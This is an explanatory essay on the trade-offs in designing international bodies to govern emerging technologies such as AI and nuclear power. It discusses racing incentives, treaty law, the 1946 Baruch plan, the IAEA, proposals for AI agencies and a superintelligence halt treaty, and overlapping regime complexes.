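# International governance of emerging technologies: the trade-offs in designing a global body

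## The design problem and the six criteria

International governance of emerging technologies is the attempt by states to agree on rules for technologies that are still developing fast and whose effects nobody yet knows well. The leading examples today are advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and genetic engineering, and earlier ones include nuclear power and civil aviation. States do this through treaties, standing organisations, expert panels and summits. *Emerging technology governance* (2023), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a grouping of mostly high-income countries, takes a broad view in which governance covers political, economic and administrative authority over how a technology develops, spreads and operates.

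National governments hold almost all the authority to govern emerging technologies. An international body, meaning any standing organisation, panel or forum that states set up to act across borders, has only the authority they give it. Its designers must decide how much authority to concentrate in it, how to coordinate many states, how to resist political pressure, how much to disclose, how to keep up with technical change and who the body answers to. A choice that helps with one of these often makes another harder.

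### Why one country's technology concerns the others

In 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and spread contamination over countries that had no say in how it was built or run. *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood et al., 2023), a briefing note for the United Nations, attributes the accident to design flaws, human error and inadequate safety regulation, all of which were domestic matters at the time. The note also describes how two research groups independently engineered strains of H5N1 bird flu in 2011 that passed more easily between mammals, and an accidental release could have led to a pandemic.

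Both AI products and the harms they cause cross borders. A person in one country can use a system that a company trained in another. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) conclude in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that national regulation may therefore fail to manage the risks even inside the country that adopts it.

Competition makes the problem worse because a state that slows down for safety may lose ground to one that does not. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment, warns that countries may face this trade-off most sharply when they think others are not taking comparable measures. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reviews economists' models of this mechanism. Armstrong and colleagues showed in 2016 how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms that choose how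 fast to advance toward a rising safety threshold while both face the same risk of disaster. In their model, low risk sustains perpetual racing, high risk rules it out, and hidden capabilities make restraint harder to maintain. Restraint therefore depends partly on knowing what a rival can do, and an outside body might supply that knowledge.

There is also some behavioural evidence. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a two-player game in which people chose between safe and unsafe development. The researchers kept the rules fixed and varied the private cost of taking risks. Players who fell behind turned to the unsafe option. The result supports the mechanism, but because the players were individuals in an idealised game, it doesn't show how strongly the mechanism affects governments.

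Even when nobody is racing, safety can depend on the least careful actor. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which each member can launch a project that affects all the others. They assume that every member wants only the common good. If each acts on its own judgement, the group still launches such projects more often than it should, because a single member who overestimates a project's value can launch it alone.

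Suppose that *n* laboratories could each run a harmful experiment, and that each has an independent probability *p* of wrongly judging it worthwhile. The probability that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With ten laboratories and an error rate of one in ten, this is about 65 percent. Laboratories that share evidence tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers the probability, but adding laboratories can only raise it or leave it unchanged.

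Not every shared danger has this structure. In Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, the economist Scott Barrett contrasts three dangers. A single country could deflect an asteroid without a treaty and would have every reason to pay for it. Slowing climate change depends on the sum of what all countries do, so each has a reason to wait for the others to act. Eradicating smallpox depended on the weakest link: the last endemic case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and a failure to isolate that one patient could have kept the disease alive. Somalia's government collapsed in 1991, and Barrett doubts that eradication would succeed today. A technology that one careless laboratory can turn into a disaster resembles smallpox, and a body that governs it has to account for the states least able or willing to cooperate.

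### Treaties, consent and the limits of compulsion

The basic tool is the treaty, which the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) defines as a written agreement between states under international law. Negotiators first adopt a text; in the glossary of DIRCO, South Africa's foreign ministry, adoption is the act that establishes a treaty's form and content. Adoption alone does not oblige a state to comply. For that the state must give its consent by a further formal act, commonly ratification, and the treaty must enter into force, often after a set number of states have ratified. A state that did not sign may be able to join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification, according to the IAEA's *Glossary of select depositary terms*. (The IAEA, or International Atomic Energy Agency, is the body that inspects civilian nuclear material.)

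Many treaties create a secretariat, the permanent staff who prepare meetings, collect reports and in some cases carry out inspections. Other arrangements operate with much less. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, scored fifteen AI governance instruments and institutions from 0 to 5 by counting how many of five parts each had in place: a published charter, permanent staff, a budget, voting rules and a settled list of members. The European Union's AI Act scored 5, and the Global Partnership on AI, a grouping of mostly advanced economies, scored 4. The AI summits at Bletchley and Seoul scored 2. WAICO, which China proposed in 2025, scored 1 because in June 2026 it had a name, a host city and a statement of purpose but little formal structure.

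A state that refuses to join a treaty remains largely outside its reach, and one that joins and then cheats may suffer very little. Barrett's example is the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate agreement, which the United States stayed out of. Canada joined, but by the time Barrett wrote, its emissions were over 30 percent above its limit, and the treaty gave it no incentive to comply. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, is also designed without the power to compel a sovereign state. The UN Security Council comes closest to an exception because it can order sanctions or authorise force, but any of its five permanent members can veto such a step.

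States often comply without being forced to. Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal (2001), in *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, observed that governments typically obeyed the rulings of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which has no enforcement power of its own but authorises the injured country to retaliate within set limits. Governments exposed as breaking the rules also damage their reputation abroad and sometimes their standing with voters at home. More generally, the paper argues that an institution lasts only if its members gain from it over the long run, including those that must bear the burden of punishing others.

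### What a body can do

Ho and colleagues list eight functions that international institutions could perform for advanced AI. Five are enough to organise the discussion of technologies in general.

A body may assess the science, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does by drawing together research for governments. It may set standards, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for air travel. It may verify whether parties are keeping their commitments, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with inspections, environmental samples and satellite images. It may enforce rules by imposing penalties or, more commonly, by authorising its members to impose them. Finally, it may share benefits. Gavi, an international partnership, widens access to vaccines. Benefits can also encourage restraint, as when the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered peaceful nuclear technology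 to states that agreed to forgo nuclear weapons.

Ho and colleagues add tasks more specific to AI, including joint safety research and control over inputs such as compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. They expect a scientific panel to have to resist political interference, and a standards body to struggle to attract members and keep pace with new risks. A state might therefore accept an international panel on a technology but reject international inspectors, without being inconsistent.

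### Six criteria for judging a design

Whatever its functions, a proposed body raises six questions.

| Criterion | Meaning | Question that tests for it |
|---|---|---|
| Centralisation | The degree to which authority over an issue sits in a single international institution | If two institutions disagree, does one have the last word? |
| Coordination | The degree to which states and institutions act consistently with one another and leave no gaps | Can a developer escape a rule by moving its work elsewhere? |
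| Politicisation | The steering of a body's technical or impartial work by the interests of states or other powerful actors | Would the finding be the same if it concerned a weaker state? |
| Transparency | Disclosure, by states and companies to the body or by the body to the public | What must developers show the body, and what must the body publish? |
| Adaptation | A body's ability to change its rules and methods as the technology changes | How long does an outdated rule stay in force? |
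| Accountability | The ability of others to demand reasons from a body, judge its conduct and impose consequences | When the body errs, who can make it answer? |

Centralisation is a structural feature, not a merit in itself. It is also a matter of degree. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) places trade near the centralised end and environmental protection nearer the decentralised end. Politicisation is a fault that a body dependent on governments can limit but not remove. It may also set in after the technical work is over. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that the IAEA's legitimacy weakens when its findings enter political processes that great powers dominate.

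Transparency needs more care than the other terms because disclosure to inspectors can conflict with disclosure to the public. A company may open its records to inspectors because the public will not see them. Transparency also does not guarantee accountability, since a body can publish every decision and still face no consequence for a bad one.

Adaptation involves a timing problem, which the OECD chapter calls the Collingridge dilemma. Early rules may constrain a technology before anyone understands it, but waiting may make rules expensive or impossible to apply. A body that can easily revise its rules can start earlier with less risk.

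### Five features that designers control

The criteria describe how well a body works, not what negotiators write into an agreement. Koremenos and colleagues sort the contents of agreements under five headings: membership, scope, centralisation, control and flexibility. Their theory, rational design, assumes that states build institutions to further their own goals, so differences in design are deliberate responses to differences in the problem. One of their examples is an imagined trade in cloned human organs.

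Membership, the choice of who belongs, affects coordination. If countries with advanced medical industries made rules for cloned organs among themselves, for example, the excluded states might evade or undermine those rules. Membership also affects accountability, because members can question a body's officials in ways that outsiders cannot.

Scope is the range of issues an agreement covers. The organ agreement might cover only cloning, or health and trade as well. A wider scope can close gaps between sets of rules and lets states exchange concessions, so that a country that loses on one issue gains on another. It also makes bargaining harder, and a failure on one issue can cause the rest to fail. Widening the scope may improve coordination but make adaptation harder.

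Centralisation, as a design feature, concerns whether one institution gathers information, hosts bargaining, judges disputes or enforces rulings. Gathering information is the least intrusive of these tasks. The International Monetary Fund (IMF), for instance, collects and publishes its members' balance-of-payments figures, so that each member does not have to do this alone. The choice of which tasks to centralise affects transparency and coordination. It also affects centralisation in the wider sense once the tasks carry authority.

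Control means the voting rules, how senior officials are chosen and where funds come from. Large economies have more votes in the IMF, and each permanent member of the Security Council has a veto. Politicisation and accountability depend heavily on these rules. Control and centralisation can change independently. Moving all data collection into one office, for example, usually has little effect on who governs the institution.

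Flexibility comes in two kinds. An escape clause gives a state in difficulty temporary relief without changing the rules. Renegotiation or an expiry date opens the rules themselves to change; commodity agreements, for example, typically run for five to seven years before members must bargain again. Both kinds help adaptation but can harm coordination. For example, states are tempted to read an escape clause more generously than its drafters intended.

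Koremenos and colleagues say that their five features are not the only ones that matter. None of the five deals directly with what a body tells the public or how people outside its membership can hold it to account. This omission is serious for technologies whose harms fall partly on countries without a voice in the body's design.

The theory also predicts which features states will choose. It links four sources of difficulty (disputes over who gains, incentives to cheat, the number and inequality of the actors, and uncertainty) to the five features in sixteen conjectures. Some of these conjectures conflict for an emerging technology. Uncertainty about the future should lead states to want flexible rules, but a large membership makes rules harder to renegotiate and so reduces flexibility. States should also restrict membership when incentives to cheat are strong, but broaden it when they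 dispute who gains. The theory suggests that they can resolve this second conflict by using membership to deal with cheating and widening the scope so that losers on one issue can be compensated on another.

The conjectures are general expectations that the article does not formally derive, and each holds everything else constant. They also assume that states have considerable foresight, although the authors accept that states misread their circumstances and make mistakes. Roger (2016), in *Preferences Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations*, calls such explanations "weak and incomplete" accounts of why states increasingly choose informal bodies. The five features are still a useful description of the available choices, even for a reader who doubts that states make them rationally.

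### Where the goals pull apart

Four tensions recur in almost every proposal.

| Tension | Reason to want more of the first | Difficulty it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Authority against capture | A strong body can settle disputes and influence powerful states | It gives those who want to control it one valuable target |
| Inspection against secrecy | Inspectors need access to sites, records or systems | The same access can expose military and commercial secrets |
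| Speed against consent | Quick decisions keep rules close to the technology | Each state wants time to agree, or the right to refuse |
| Wide membership against strict rules | More members leave fewer places outside the rules | Reluctant states may join only if the rules ask less of them |

Capture means control of a body by those it should oversee. Cihon and colleagues explain that concentrating authority can make lobbying cheaper, because a company or government has to win over only one institution. Inspection creates a tension because an agreement to forgo a weapon is worth little if nobody can check it, but states are reluctant to reveal information that could leave them vulnerable. A thorough check also reveals more when the technology is more sensitive.

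Trade negotiations show how requiring consent can slow agreement. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts of 26 percent. The Uruguay Round, which began in 1986 and involved 125 parties, took 91 months to agree on cuts of 38 percent. The later talks also covered harder subjects, so the larger number of parties does not explain the whole delay.

The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change illustrates the trade-off between broad membership and strict obligations. Negotiators expected the US Senate to reject a treaty with firm obligations, so they settled on national pledges with few legal duties, which the president could accept without a Senate vote. The weaker terms applied to every other party too. Guey and colleagues find the same trade-off in AI governance, where some bodies accept a smaller membership to keep it cohesive, while WAICO's proposed design accepts weaker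 common norms in order to admit any state.

### Five views of how to build the body

Supporters of a strong central body want one institution with real authority over the technology, and many take the IAEA as their model. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites Robinson's proposal for an International Artificial Intelligence Agency by 2028. Others think no single institution can do the job and favour a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions with none in charge. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds this alternative in criticism of the IAEA model. Supporters of a small group would start with the few states that matter most, much as *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) proposes a core track mainly for countries with significant capabilities in advanced AI. Advocates of national control would leave binding decisions to each government and limit international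 work to what governments find useful. Those who favour universal membership hold that a technology with worldwide effects needs rules that every state has helped make.

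## The case for one strong central body

If a single developer can endanger everyone, restraint by all the others achieves little. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) applies this argument to superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It estimates that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

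Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think the nuclear record sets too low a standard for AI. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired weapons outside it and North Korea did so after leaving. The world has survived those failures, but the group believes the world might not survive even one misaligned superintelligence, so it wants an agreement that covers every country able to build superintelligence.

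A central body could give each state more reason to hold back from a dangerous technology by making it more likely that others will too. Suppose that disaster is certain if anyone goes ahead, that a state rates the harm from disaster at *L*, and that going ahead would bring it an advantage worth *a*. If *k* other actors each hold back with independent probability *q*, the state does better by holding back when *qᵏL* > *a*. With ten others who are each 90 percent reliable, *qᵏ* is about 0.35, so the state must rate the harm at nearly three times the advantage. If inspections and penalties raise reliability to 99 percent, *qᵏ* rises to about 0.90, and the harm need only be about 1.1 times the advantage.

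By the same calculation, a government that fears extinction puts *L* so high that it should hold back even if it trusts few others. Governments that think the danger is small most need outside pressure, but they also have the least reason to accept a body with power over them.

### The atomic plan of 1946

Governments have seriously discussed such a body once. In January 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission to propose international controls. The US State Department asked a committee under Dean Acheson to prepare the American position. A board of consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency, did most of the drafting. The board included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos.

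A 1972 congressional study, available on GovInfo, explains why the consultants did not believe that inspection alone could work. Peaceful and military uses of atomic energy share most of their processes, so inspectors would have to watch every stage from the mine onward and judge what each operator intended. They would also need to understand the science as well as the people they were watching did, and the consultants doubted that a police force could keep up.

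*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, reproduced on the website Atomic Archive, proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the dangerous activities and carry them out itself.

| Who would run it | Activities |
|---|---|
| The Authority alone | Mining and refining uranium and thorium; holding the stockpiles; reactors and separation plants that make bomb material; research on atomic explosives |
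| States or companies, under licence | Research reactors, reactors that make radioactive materials, and power reactors, all using fuel leased from the Authority |
| States, universities and companies, with light oversight | Most other research; purifying radioactive isotopes for medicine and industry |

Ownership would make inspection easier. If states could mine uranium for peaceful purposes, an inspector would have to find out where the ore went, but if only the Authority could mine it, any other mine would be a violation. As the consultants put it, "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". They thought a secret programme large enough to matter would need too many mines, refineries and plants to stay hidden.

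The Acheson-Lilienthal report also proposed spreading the Authority's plants and stockpiles among countries in case the Authority collapsed. A state that seized those on its own soil would gain no lasting lead, because other countries would have similar plants. The report estimated that they would have a year or more before that state could make enough weapons to affect a war.

As one safeguard, the Authority was to lease out only "denatured" fuel, which supposedly could not be used in a bomb. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that this kind of denaturing is not technically possible. The licensed activities were therefore more dangerous than the consultants believed.

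### Baruch and the veto

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had appointed to the UN commission, presented a revised plan on 14 June 1946. He kept the Authority but left more mining and refining to private industry, according to Zaidi and Dafoe. His largest addition concerned punishment. *The Baruch Plan* (1946), the text of his speech on Atomic Archive, lists five violations:

- possessing or using an atomic bomb illegally
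- possessing or separating material suitable for one
- seizing the Authority's property or a plant that it had licensed
- wilfully interfering with its work
- running a dangerous project without its licence

Baruch wanted to remove the veto that the UN Charter guarantees permanent members of the Security Council, but only for atomic violations, so that none of them could block a penalty against itself. He wanted states to agree on the penalties in advance because he estimated that a state which seized one of the Authority's plants could build a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. "The bomb does not wait upon debate," he told the commission. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported a warm reception for the speech but much private criticism among delegates, who thought the veto clause unrealistic.

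The order of the steps was just as contentious. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its stock and hand over its know-how only once the controls were working. Zaidi and Dafoe describe a "hidden U.S. veto" in this sequence. An early step was a survey of Soviet resources, so the Soviet Union would have revealed secrets while the United States had given up little and could still withdraw.

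Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order five days later. States would first ban atomic weapons, then destroy existing ones within three months, and work out the controls afterwards. Each state would punish violations under its own law, and the Security Council veto would remain.

He explained his objections in a February 1947 speech printed in the UN *Security Council Official Records* (1947). He argued that the American plan would preserve a monopoly and that the United States was using continued bomb production to put pressure on others. In his view, removing the veto would breach the Charter and treat the great powers as likely violators from the start. But he agreed that violators must be punished, and he accepted that an inspection body could make some decisions by majority vote. On enforcement, the remaining question was who could order penalties against a great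 power.

On 31 December 1946, the commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals, by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote did not settle the matter, because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. The talks continued until November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

A compromise on the veto would probably not have saved the plan. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto had little strategic value, because the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war. Stalin had also ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, before the commission existed. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, a commentary on Soviet archive documents, reports Gromyko saying forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. The United States had its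 own reason to keep the bomb. It was rapidly demobilising its conventional forces and saw Soviet troops as a threat to Europe, according to OSTI's *International Control*, a history from the US Department of Energy. The episode is strong evidence of how hard it is to win consent, but since nobody built the Authority, we can learn little from it about whether the Authority would have worked.

### The weaker agency of 1957

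The IAEA grew out of a more modest proposal, made by President Eisenhower in December 1953, for an agency to promote the peaceful use of atomic energy. A conference at UN headquarters adopted its statute in 1956, and the agency began work the following year. States kept their own mines, reactors and enrichment plants. The agency would help them use nuclear technology and check that they did not use anything it supplied, or anything they placed under its supervision, for military purposes.

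All members of the International Atomic Energy Agency sit in its General Conference. A smaller Board of Governors takes most of the decisions, usually by simple majority and without a veto, and a Director General runs the staff. If a state breaks its undertakings, the Board can cut off assistance and ask for the return of material. Only the General Conference can suspend the state's membership privileges, by a two-thirds majority and on the Board's recommendation. The Board also reports the breach to the Security Council, where the permanent members have a veto. This enforcement system is close to the one Gromyko described in 1947, in which the inspection body decides by majority but serious penalties need the consent of the great powers. The agency also relies on inspecting dangerous activities that remain in national hands, a method Lilienthal's consultants had rejected.

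### Four models for AI in 2023

When researchers turned to AI, they borrowed from several institutions. Ho and colleagues grouped their eight functions into four possible bodies.

| Proposed body | Task | Precedents | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Build expert agreement on risks and opportunities | The UN climate panel | Little settled science to protect it from political pressure |
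| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance | The civil aviation organisation; the IAEA | Persuading states to join and deciding which systems to cover |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Develop or buy advanced AI and widen access to it | The vaccine partnership Gavi; the Authority proposed in 1946 | Spreading technology that others could misuse |
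| AI Safety Project | Bring researchers together to work on safety | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Getting access to companies' models without draining their safety teams |

Only the Governance Organization resembles a strong central body, and Ho and colleagues left open how strong it would be. In the weakest version, states would report on their own compliance. A stronger version would check whether national regulators were doing their job, and the strongest would inspect large data centres. To attract members, the organisation could make access to AI systems or computing power conditional on joining. States could also refuse AI imports from countries it had not certified, much as they close their airspace to flights from countries without aviation certification.

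The four models separate tasks that the 1946 plan combined. Lilienthal's consultants wanted the same staff to develop the technology and police it, because they thought only people at the forefront would recognise a new danger. Separating the tasks loses that advantage, but it means no single institution both owns the most powerful systems and decides who else may build them.

### A draft treaty and a joint project

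The November 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues is much closer to Baruch's in ambition. It includes draft treaty articles and would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

| | Baruch's plan (1946) | Scher and colleagues' draft (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Worldwide, by treaty | A coalition led by the United States and China, open to all |
| Powers | Own or manage dangerous activities; license and inspect the rest | Ban large training runs and some research; locate and monitor AI chips |
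| Voting | No veto over penalties for atomic violations | An Executive Council that starts with two members, so neither can outvote the other |
| Trigger for action | Any of five listed violations | A breach of the limits, or work towards superintelligence anywhere |
| Penalty | Fixed in advance, immediate and certain | Diplomatic pressure and sanctions, then action to disrupt the project |

The two plans differ most on the veto. Baruch wanted to be able to punish a great power against its will. A council of two cannot vote to do that, although either member could still act alone.

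The draft would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a run uses, and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need no permission. The upper limit is low by 2025 standards, since training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

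Limits on computing power would not work for long by themselves. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP to train would fall below the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP after a little more than four years. The draft therefore restricts research into better algorithms too. Interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies would help check compliance among the thousands or tens of thousands of people able to do such work.

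The comparison with 1946 is weakest for algorithms. A large stock of unregistered chips resembles an unauthorised uranium mine, because its existence is the violation. But a new algorithm needs no mine or factory, so inspectors would have to judge what a researcher was working on, which Lilienthal's consultants hoped to avoid.

A joint international project would follow the 1946 model more closely. In 2023 Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, the only institution that would be allowed to develop the most advanced AI, while its members banned such work elsewhere. Scher and colleagues think this is too risky for now because nobody, including an international body, knows how to make such systems safe. But they suggest a globally monitored development project as one possible condition for eventually lifting their ban. The choice between the designs depends largely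 on whether safety research can succeed without building more capable systems.

### If the body fails

A mistake by a single central body affects everyone. If the body sets its training limit too high, no second regulator can catch a dangerous system. If it sets the limit too low, every country loses useful technology at once. The body's collapse could also restart the race in all its member states at the same time.

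The 1946 plan spread the plants out and relied on the long delay between seizing one and building an arsenal. The 2025 draft also leaves chips inside many countries, but the delay could be much shorter because, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, a government that broke the agreement might be able to train a dangerous system quickly on existing chips. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them could extend the warning time to a decade or more, but it would also end many safe uses of AI. They chose to keep the chips and rely on early detection and the will to respond, which leaves less time for a slow or divided council to act.

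### Who restrains the body

A body strong enough to stop dangerous AI could also abuse its power. The draft calls for concentrating chips in monitored facilities, watching training runs and keeping track of researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse these powers but argue that the present course is worse, because between one and ten people might end up controlling the first superintelligence. That is a fair argument against having no agreement, but it does not rule out a weaker one with less surveillance.

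A narrow mandate would reduce the danger. Lilienthal's consultants wanted the Authority to centralise only what security required, and the 2025 draft exempts applications such as self-driving cars. But the boundary has to move as the technology changes. Scher and colleagues expect that their research restrictions might have to extend to new ways of building AI. A narrow mandate therefore protects members only if someone other than the body's own staff must approve each extension. The consultants saw this problem in 1946 but did not say which changes would need the consent of states.

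Divided powers offer another check. The consultants suggested that a UN organ, perhaps the Security Council, should oversee the Authority much as US congressional committees examine budgets and investigate agencies. The 2025 draft lets the United States and China verify compliance independently, so neither has to trust the other or the shared technical staff. This protects the two countries from each other, but it would give other countries little protection if the two agreed to use the system for their own benefit.

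An expiry date would force members to decide whether they still wanted the body. The 2025 draft sets no expiry date for the ban, which would last until the danger had passed, perhaps after safety researchers had built up years of successful results. This makes sense because, with a fixed end date, every government would know when to be ready to race. Expiry dates suit the body's most intrusive powers better. The authority to track researchers, for example, could lapse every few years unless members renewed it, while the limit on training stayed in place.

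### Whether leading states will consent

Scher and colleagues concede that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to accept a halt. They expect this to change if leaders come to understand the danger, and they propose starting with confidence-building and transparency, then moving to binding limits.

Events in 1946 support only part of this hope. Zaidi and Dafoe find that fear of the bomb, after a catastrophic war, made radical proposals respectable and even turned them into official policy. But the support did not last, and by mid-1946 the US administration had lost whatever hope it had in international control and was negotiating for propaganda. The Soviet Union was doing much the same.

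Some conditions for international control are better now than in 1946, when the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons and any sequence of steps favoured one side. Two countries with similar AI capabilities could open their facilities at the same time. But Zaidi and Dafoe point out that private companies lead AI development, the technology already has great economic value, and its risks are harder to see than those of nuclear weapons, which had already destroyed two cities. These conditions make control harder.

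Narrow mandates, expiry dates and divided powers reduce what a government gives up by joining, which may be enough to persuade one that already fears the technology. But they give the body no leverage over a leading power that doesn't fear it. The coalition in the 2025 draft could put heavy pressure on a small state, but its last resort against the United States or China would be a confrontation between nuclear powers.

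## The case for many overlapping institutions

A plan for one strong body fails if a leading power refuses to join it. To avoid depending on that one decision, supporters of a regime complex would let groups of states act where they already agree and then connect the results.

Keohane and Victor (2010), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, place international arrangements on a scale from one institution with comprehensive rules to scattered institutions with hardly any links. They expect a single institution only where almost all the most powerful actors want similar things across a broad issue. On their view, states whose interests differ tend to end up with something in between, a regime complex, and the practical task is to make it work well.

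### How a regime complex changes its rules

*The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources* (Raustiala and Victor, 2004) used the term "regime complex" to describe the rules on seeds, plant extracts and plant genes. Five institutions covered the subject, and none outranked the others.

| Institution | What it did |
|---|---|
| Plant variety convention (1961) | Gave breeders rights over the varieties they developed |
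| UN Food and Agriculture Organization | Declared plant genetic resources the common heritage of mankind in 1983 |
| International network of crop research centres | Ran gene banks that were open to all |
| WTO agreement on intellectual property | Required members to protect new plant varieties |
| Convention on Biological Diversity (1992) | Supported each state's rights over its own wild plants and called for sharing the benefits |

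These rules came into conflict once biotechnology made plant genes valuable. Seed and drug companies wanted patents on what they developed, while developing countries wanted control of the wild plants those companies used. By the early 1990s the biodiversity convention let a state restrict access to its plants, but the gene banks were still giving samples to anyone.

The gene banks first tried to ignore the new rules or to separate samples collected before and after 1992, but neither approach worked. A modern crop variety can descend from dozens of strains, so nobody could say how much of its value came from each country. After about a decade of experience and argument, states adopted a new treaty that put 35 food crops and 29 feed crops into a common pool. Anyone who sells a product developed from the pool pays part of the profit into a fund for conservation.

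Raustiala and Victor think regime complexes often develop through conflicts between institutions. Negotiators agree on broad rules because they cannot work out every detail across several treaties. Conflicts then appear where two institutions overlap, and negotiators take up those conflicts in the next round. States sometimes create a conflict deliberately to force a change elsewhere, and they take each issue to whichever forum suits them best.

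The seed case shows that overlapping institutions can correct a bad rule without a central authority, but also that the correction can be slow. The dispute over seed samples lasted ten years and did limited harm, but several generations of AI could be developed during a similar dispute over who may train a dangerous system.

### Why several institutions may adapt better

Keohane and Victor see two advantages in a regime complex, a set of overlapping institutions. Different groups of states can adopt different rules for different problems, and each institution can change at its own speed. When a single comprehensive institution makes mistakes, states cannot easily escape them because they have no alternative to it.

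Advocates of overlapping institutions draw their main evidence from the Kyoto Protocol. One of its schemes gave credits for cutting emissions in developing countries. Studies suggested that perhaps two-thirds or more of the credits did not represent real cuts, yet reform inside the UN process proved very difficult. Kazakhstan tried for over a decade to join the group of countries that could take part in Kyoto's carbon markets, and failed. The parent climate convention lacked formal voting procedures for years because adopting them required unanimity and oil exporters refused.

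Keohane and Victor proposed letting governments set their own, stricter rules for credits and open their markets to any country that matched those rules. Buyers would be liable for bad credits, so they would have a reason to check quality. Governments could then see which rules worked before trying to agree on common ones.

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won a Nobel prize for her work on shared resources, argued more broadly for many centres of decision-making, which she called polycentric governance. In *Polycentric systems for coping with collective action and global environmental change* (2010), she applied the idea to climate change. Cities, regions and countries can each try rules that fit their own conditions, measure the results and learn from one another. People may also be more willing to act when they see others nearby taking responsibility.

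Several countries could require different safety tests for AI and compare which ones find real faults. This approach depends on someone publishing comparable results. It also depends on the failures being survivable, so it suits consumer products better than experiments that could cause a pandemic.

Neither is an argument that more institutions are always better. In a lecture also called *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, Keohane (2010) accepted that an ideal comprehensive regime would be preferable if politics allowed one. He and Victor also proposed six tests for a regime complex: whether its parts are compatible, whether others can hold them to account, whether they produce net benefits, whether the rules are clear, whether they can survive political shocks, and whether they follow the science and can be revised. They rated the climate arrangements of 1997 to 2008 poorly on all six.

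### A committee that connects existing efforts

In 2015 Gary Marchant and Wendell Wallach proposed a modest way to make scattered institutions work together. *Coordinating Technology Governance*, their article in the magazine Issues in Science and Technology, describes a Governance Coordination Committee for each major emerging technology. The committee would not regulate. It would

- keep track of the laws, standards and voluntary codes that apply to the technology
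- identify gaps, overlaps and contradictions
- bring companies, officials, researchers and campaign groups together to discuss them
- recommend solutions and give the public reliable information

The committee would look first for voluntary solutions and recommend legislation only where those were impossible or insufficient. It would still have some influence over companies, because it could warn an industry that it would recommend a more burdensome law if the industry did not regulate itself.

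Marchant and Wallach had seen more than a dozen voluntary schemes for nanotechnology appear with little coordination. The closest precedent for their committee was the International Council on Nanotechnology, now closed, which collected research on risks and published advice on handling nanomaterials. Its money came mainly from industry members, who paid $50,000 a year, and some campaign groups were reluctant to take part. A coordinator with no legal powers depends on its reputation for fairness, so it matters a great deal who funds it.

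The proposal was for the United States, where a committee could report a gap to a legislature with the power to fill it. An international committee would have to report gaps to governments, any of which could decline to act.

### Strengthening the bodies that exist

Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Global AI governance*, apply the same approach to AI internationally. They call the existing arrangement a weak regime complex because its institutions have some links but mostly work separately. All G20 members endorsed fairness in AI, but the principle was vague enough to cover both European moves to ban facial recognition and Chinese systems that recognise ethnicity. All 193 UNESCO members adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but fewer than a quarter had worked with UNESCO to apply it by the time Roberts and colleagues wrote.

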